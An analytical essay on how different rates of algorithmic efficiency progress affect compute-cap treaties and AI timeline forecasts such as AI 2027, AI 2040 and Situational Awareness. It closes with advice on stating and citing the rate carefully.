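Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. In five years, the largest training run allowed under the compute limit would still be equivalent to less than a tenth of that at the lowest rate of algorithmic progress, but a thousand times as much at the highest.

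A regulator who wants to hold capability constant has to lower the compute cap each year by the same factor that algorithmic efficiency rises. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) separates two effects of rising efficiency. More developers can reach a given level of performance, and the leading developers can reach a higher one. A fixed cap slows the leaders because they can no longer add compute, but it doesn't stop smaller developers from catching up.

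### A proposed treaty with this cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with this limit. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

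The proposal cites the 2024 study's rate of 3 times a year. Scher and colleagues point out that, at that rate, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor shrinks threefold each year, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous. The limit of 16 chips would fall below a single chip in about two and a half years. This would take about six years at 1.57 times a year, and a little over one year at 10 times a year.

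Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After five years of algorithmic progress, the same chips could match that run in about six months if algorithms became 1.57 times as efficient each year, in about a week if they became 3 times as efficient, and in 26 minutes if they became 10 times as efficient. The 26-minute figure is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to project tenfold yearly progress for five years at constant compute.

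Scher and colleagues conclude that limits on compute aren't enough and that the treaty must also restrict research on AI algorithms. They acknowledge that this is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady trend, since inspectors might have little warning of another discovery as large as the transformer.

Aaron Scher, the treaty's first author, also made the much higher estimate of catch-up progress described earlier, which he put at 20 times a year overall. After five years at that rate, training at the cap would be equivalent to using 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP with the algorithms available at the start, and his case for restricting research would be stronger than the one in the treaty.

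### Why the rate might differ under a cap

The threefold annual rate comes from years when training compute was doubling about every six months. If part of the measured gain depended on that growth, progress under a compute cap would be slower. Forethought's calculation at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP gave a doubling time of 13 months for algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, after five years, a training run at the cap would match a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the algorithms available at the start, a tenth of the threefold projection. The 13-month figure also includes the one-time gain from replacing the LSTM, so future progress could be slower still.

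Forethought argues that if most past gains were scale-dependent, a hard cap under the treaty would hold better than Scher and colleagues expect, and there would be less need to ban and monitor research.

This is a good argument against using 3 as the default, but it doesn't answer the worry about sudden jumps. In the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, at slightly above 10²² FLOP, the transformer was already about 350 times as efficient as the LSTM. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2012 would have left researchers plenty of compute to discover the transformer and get a very large gain from it, and would only have limited how much further the gain could grow.

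Progress could also be faster than threefold a year at first. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, many of which took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If developers could distil those models into smaller ones, they would be catching up to a known level of capability, which the evidence suggests happens at about tenfold a year. That pace would probably fall as the capped models approached the level of the models they were distilled from. The treaty could block distillation in monitored runs, where inspectors would allow only approved methods, but runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

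The 1.57 rate could also mislead anyone setting a compute cap, because the researchers measured it at 10¹⁹ FLOP or less. Methods that do nothing at that scale may help considerably at 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Growing compute while slowing algorithms

*AI 2040*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes nearly the opposite approach. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Forethought, training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035, while governments try to slow algorithmic progress.

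Under the plan, compute would contribute six orders of magnitude in about nine years. If the attempt to slow algorithms failed completely, algorithmic progress would add 1.8 orders of magnitude at a rate of 1.57 times a year, 4.3 at 3 times, and 9 at 10 times. The planned pace therefore depends heavily on whether governments can slow algorithmic progress.

Forethought doubts that they can. If scale-dependent methods become easier to notice as training runs grow, a ban would have to suppress increasingly obvious discoveries.

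*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a different objection. It describes the plan as pausing software progress from about 2030 while the world's total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, AI systems could use all those chips to improve their own software, so an intelligence explosion would be much faster than one in 2030.

In the discussion of the scenario, a commenter who had worked on it for months preferred the reverse approach of heavily restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithmic research continue. The commenter guessed that in many cases this would provide 15 to 30 more years by itself. This approach works better if algorithmic gains are scale-dependent, because scarce compute would then slow algorithmic progress too. If most gains are scale-invariant, a limit on compute would lose its effect sooner.

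### A constant rate: *Situational Awareness*

In his 2024 forecast, Aschenbrenner assumed a constant rate of algorithmic progress of half an order of magnitude a year. He added another half an order of magnitude a year for compute and did not tie either rate to research spending.

Together the two trends give four orders of magnitude of effective compute in four years, or by March 2027 if counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023. At the slow end of the 2024 study's original interval, 0.26 orders a year, the same total arrives in mid-2028. At the fast end, 0.72, it arrives in mid-2026, about two years earlier. After five years, a fixed compute cap would allow about 200 times more effective compute at the fast end than at the slow end.

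Aschenbrenner's date for models that can do an AI researcher's work, 2027, has not yet passed, but the compute half of his projection can already be compared with Anthropic's models. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual estimate, and growth of half an order of magnitude a year from its release would have brought the largest runs to about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Most of that year's Claude models used less than a tenth of this. Unless Anthropic's largest models are exceptions, algorithms and post-training contributed a larger share of the progress than his even split with compute implies.

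### A rate multiplied by AI labour: *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, makes the rate depend on how much AI speeds up research. In the scenario, AI agents automate most of a leading company's research during 2027 and make it progress ten times as fast. Its authors considered this close to the single most likely outcome, but not to their median forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland note there that the authors' median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) ranged from 2028 to 2035.

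Eli Lifland, who worked on the forecasts behind the scenario, later found a mistake in how they treated the rate, which he explained on the podcast AXRP, in Filan's episode *50* (2026). The model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as fast, software would keep improving twice as fast, which ignored diminishing returns. Lifland's extreme example is an AI that could speed up today's research a million-fold. If it arrived when algorithms were close to their limit, it would make very little progress, because almost nothing would be left to find.

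A separate model of the period after full coding automation avoided this mistake. For each step, the authors estimated how many years human researchers would need from that point, then divided by the speed-up from AI. If people would need three years and AI made the work five times as fast, the step would take three-fifths of a year. The model held the supply of chips constant.

Lifland (2025) estimated in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a set of notes for a revised forecast, that recent software progress was about 4-fold a year. He then raised the estimate to 6.3-fold, a third more on a logarithmic scale, to account for methods whose gains grow with compute. Forethought uses the same kind of gain to argue for a lower rate. Both adjustments can be right because Lifland was estimating progress while training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, and Forethought was considering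 constant compute. But Lifland also expected compute growth to fall to 1.55-fold a year between 2028 and 2031, which should remove most of his upward adjustment.

By August 2026, *AI 2027* could be compared with more than a year of events. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI progress had gone about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. It judged that the section on coding automation in early 2026 had been accurate, but that China had not made the concentrated national effort predicted for the middle of the year. The measure closest to algorithmic progress, the speed-up that AI gives to software research, was further behind the scenario than most other measures, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start.

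### A rate tied to research inputs: the AI Futures Model

The project's next model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), calculates software progress from research labour, compute for experiments and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. It also allows for diminishing returns to research.

With the typical settings that Lifland chose, the older model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. The authors divided this delay of about five years as follows.

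| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before full coding automation, including diminishing returns | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute counted as a research input | 1 year |
| Other changed settings | 1 year |

Improvements to the model changed the authors' views more than new evidence did, so their assumptions about what drives the rate moved the forecast by several years. The whole published interval moves Aschenbrenner's date by less than that.

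The forecasts have since moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, so their dates aren't directly comparable.

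The August update added a simpler method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding instead of using a rate of algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times, expected the part above 1 to double every five months, and guessed that the Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives mid-2028. But the current speed-up is uncertain, and if it is only 1.04 times, roughly his lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

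The update also changed the full model to account for the time it takes to train a new AI system. Researchers can't benefit from a better training method until they have used it in a training run, so the change makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### A rate tied to compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues tie progress most directly to compute. In their forecast, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A time horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every fourteen, and a 100-fold increase would take nearly eight years instead of four.

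A forecaster who projected constant algorithmic progress at the estimated 3.5 times a year would predict a much smaller delay from the same slowdown. At that rate, effective compute grows 14-fold a year when compute grows fourfold. If compute growth fell to twofold, effective compute would still grow sevenfold a year, and reaching a given level would take about 36% longer instead of twice as long.

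### How to use the figure

A forecast should carry a range of rates through the whole calculation, as Epoch AI has done for years. Its *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775, and adjusts separately for how well progress in one field transfers to others. Over five years, that interval gives a gain of 17-fold to 7,500-fold.

Averaging the possible rates before forecasting can hide the outcomes that matter most. Suppose a regulator thinks rates of 1.57, 3 and 10 times a year are equally likely. Their average on a logarithmic scale gives a gain of about 600-fold in five years, but there is a one-in-three chance of a 100,000-fold gain. A compute cap meant to prevent dangerous models has to be safe in that case too. If regulators reset the cap every year after testing the best models trained under it, an error in the rate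 would compound for only one year before they could correct it.

The reference algorithm also has to suit the purpose. A compute limit set in 2027 should measure progress from the methods of 2027, not from an LSTM. The forecaster should state whether the rate is measured at a fixed pre-training loss or at fixed benchmark scores.

A forecaster who cites the rate should also state the date when the data end and the assumed growth of compute, both for experiments and for the largest training run. If the forecaster expects compute growth to slow, they should say whether algorithmic progress will slow with it, and why. A careful citation of the 2024 study might read: "The compute needed to reach a given pre-training loss fell about threefold a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64, among models released from 2012 to 2023, while training compute doubled about every six months."
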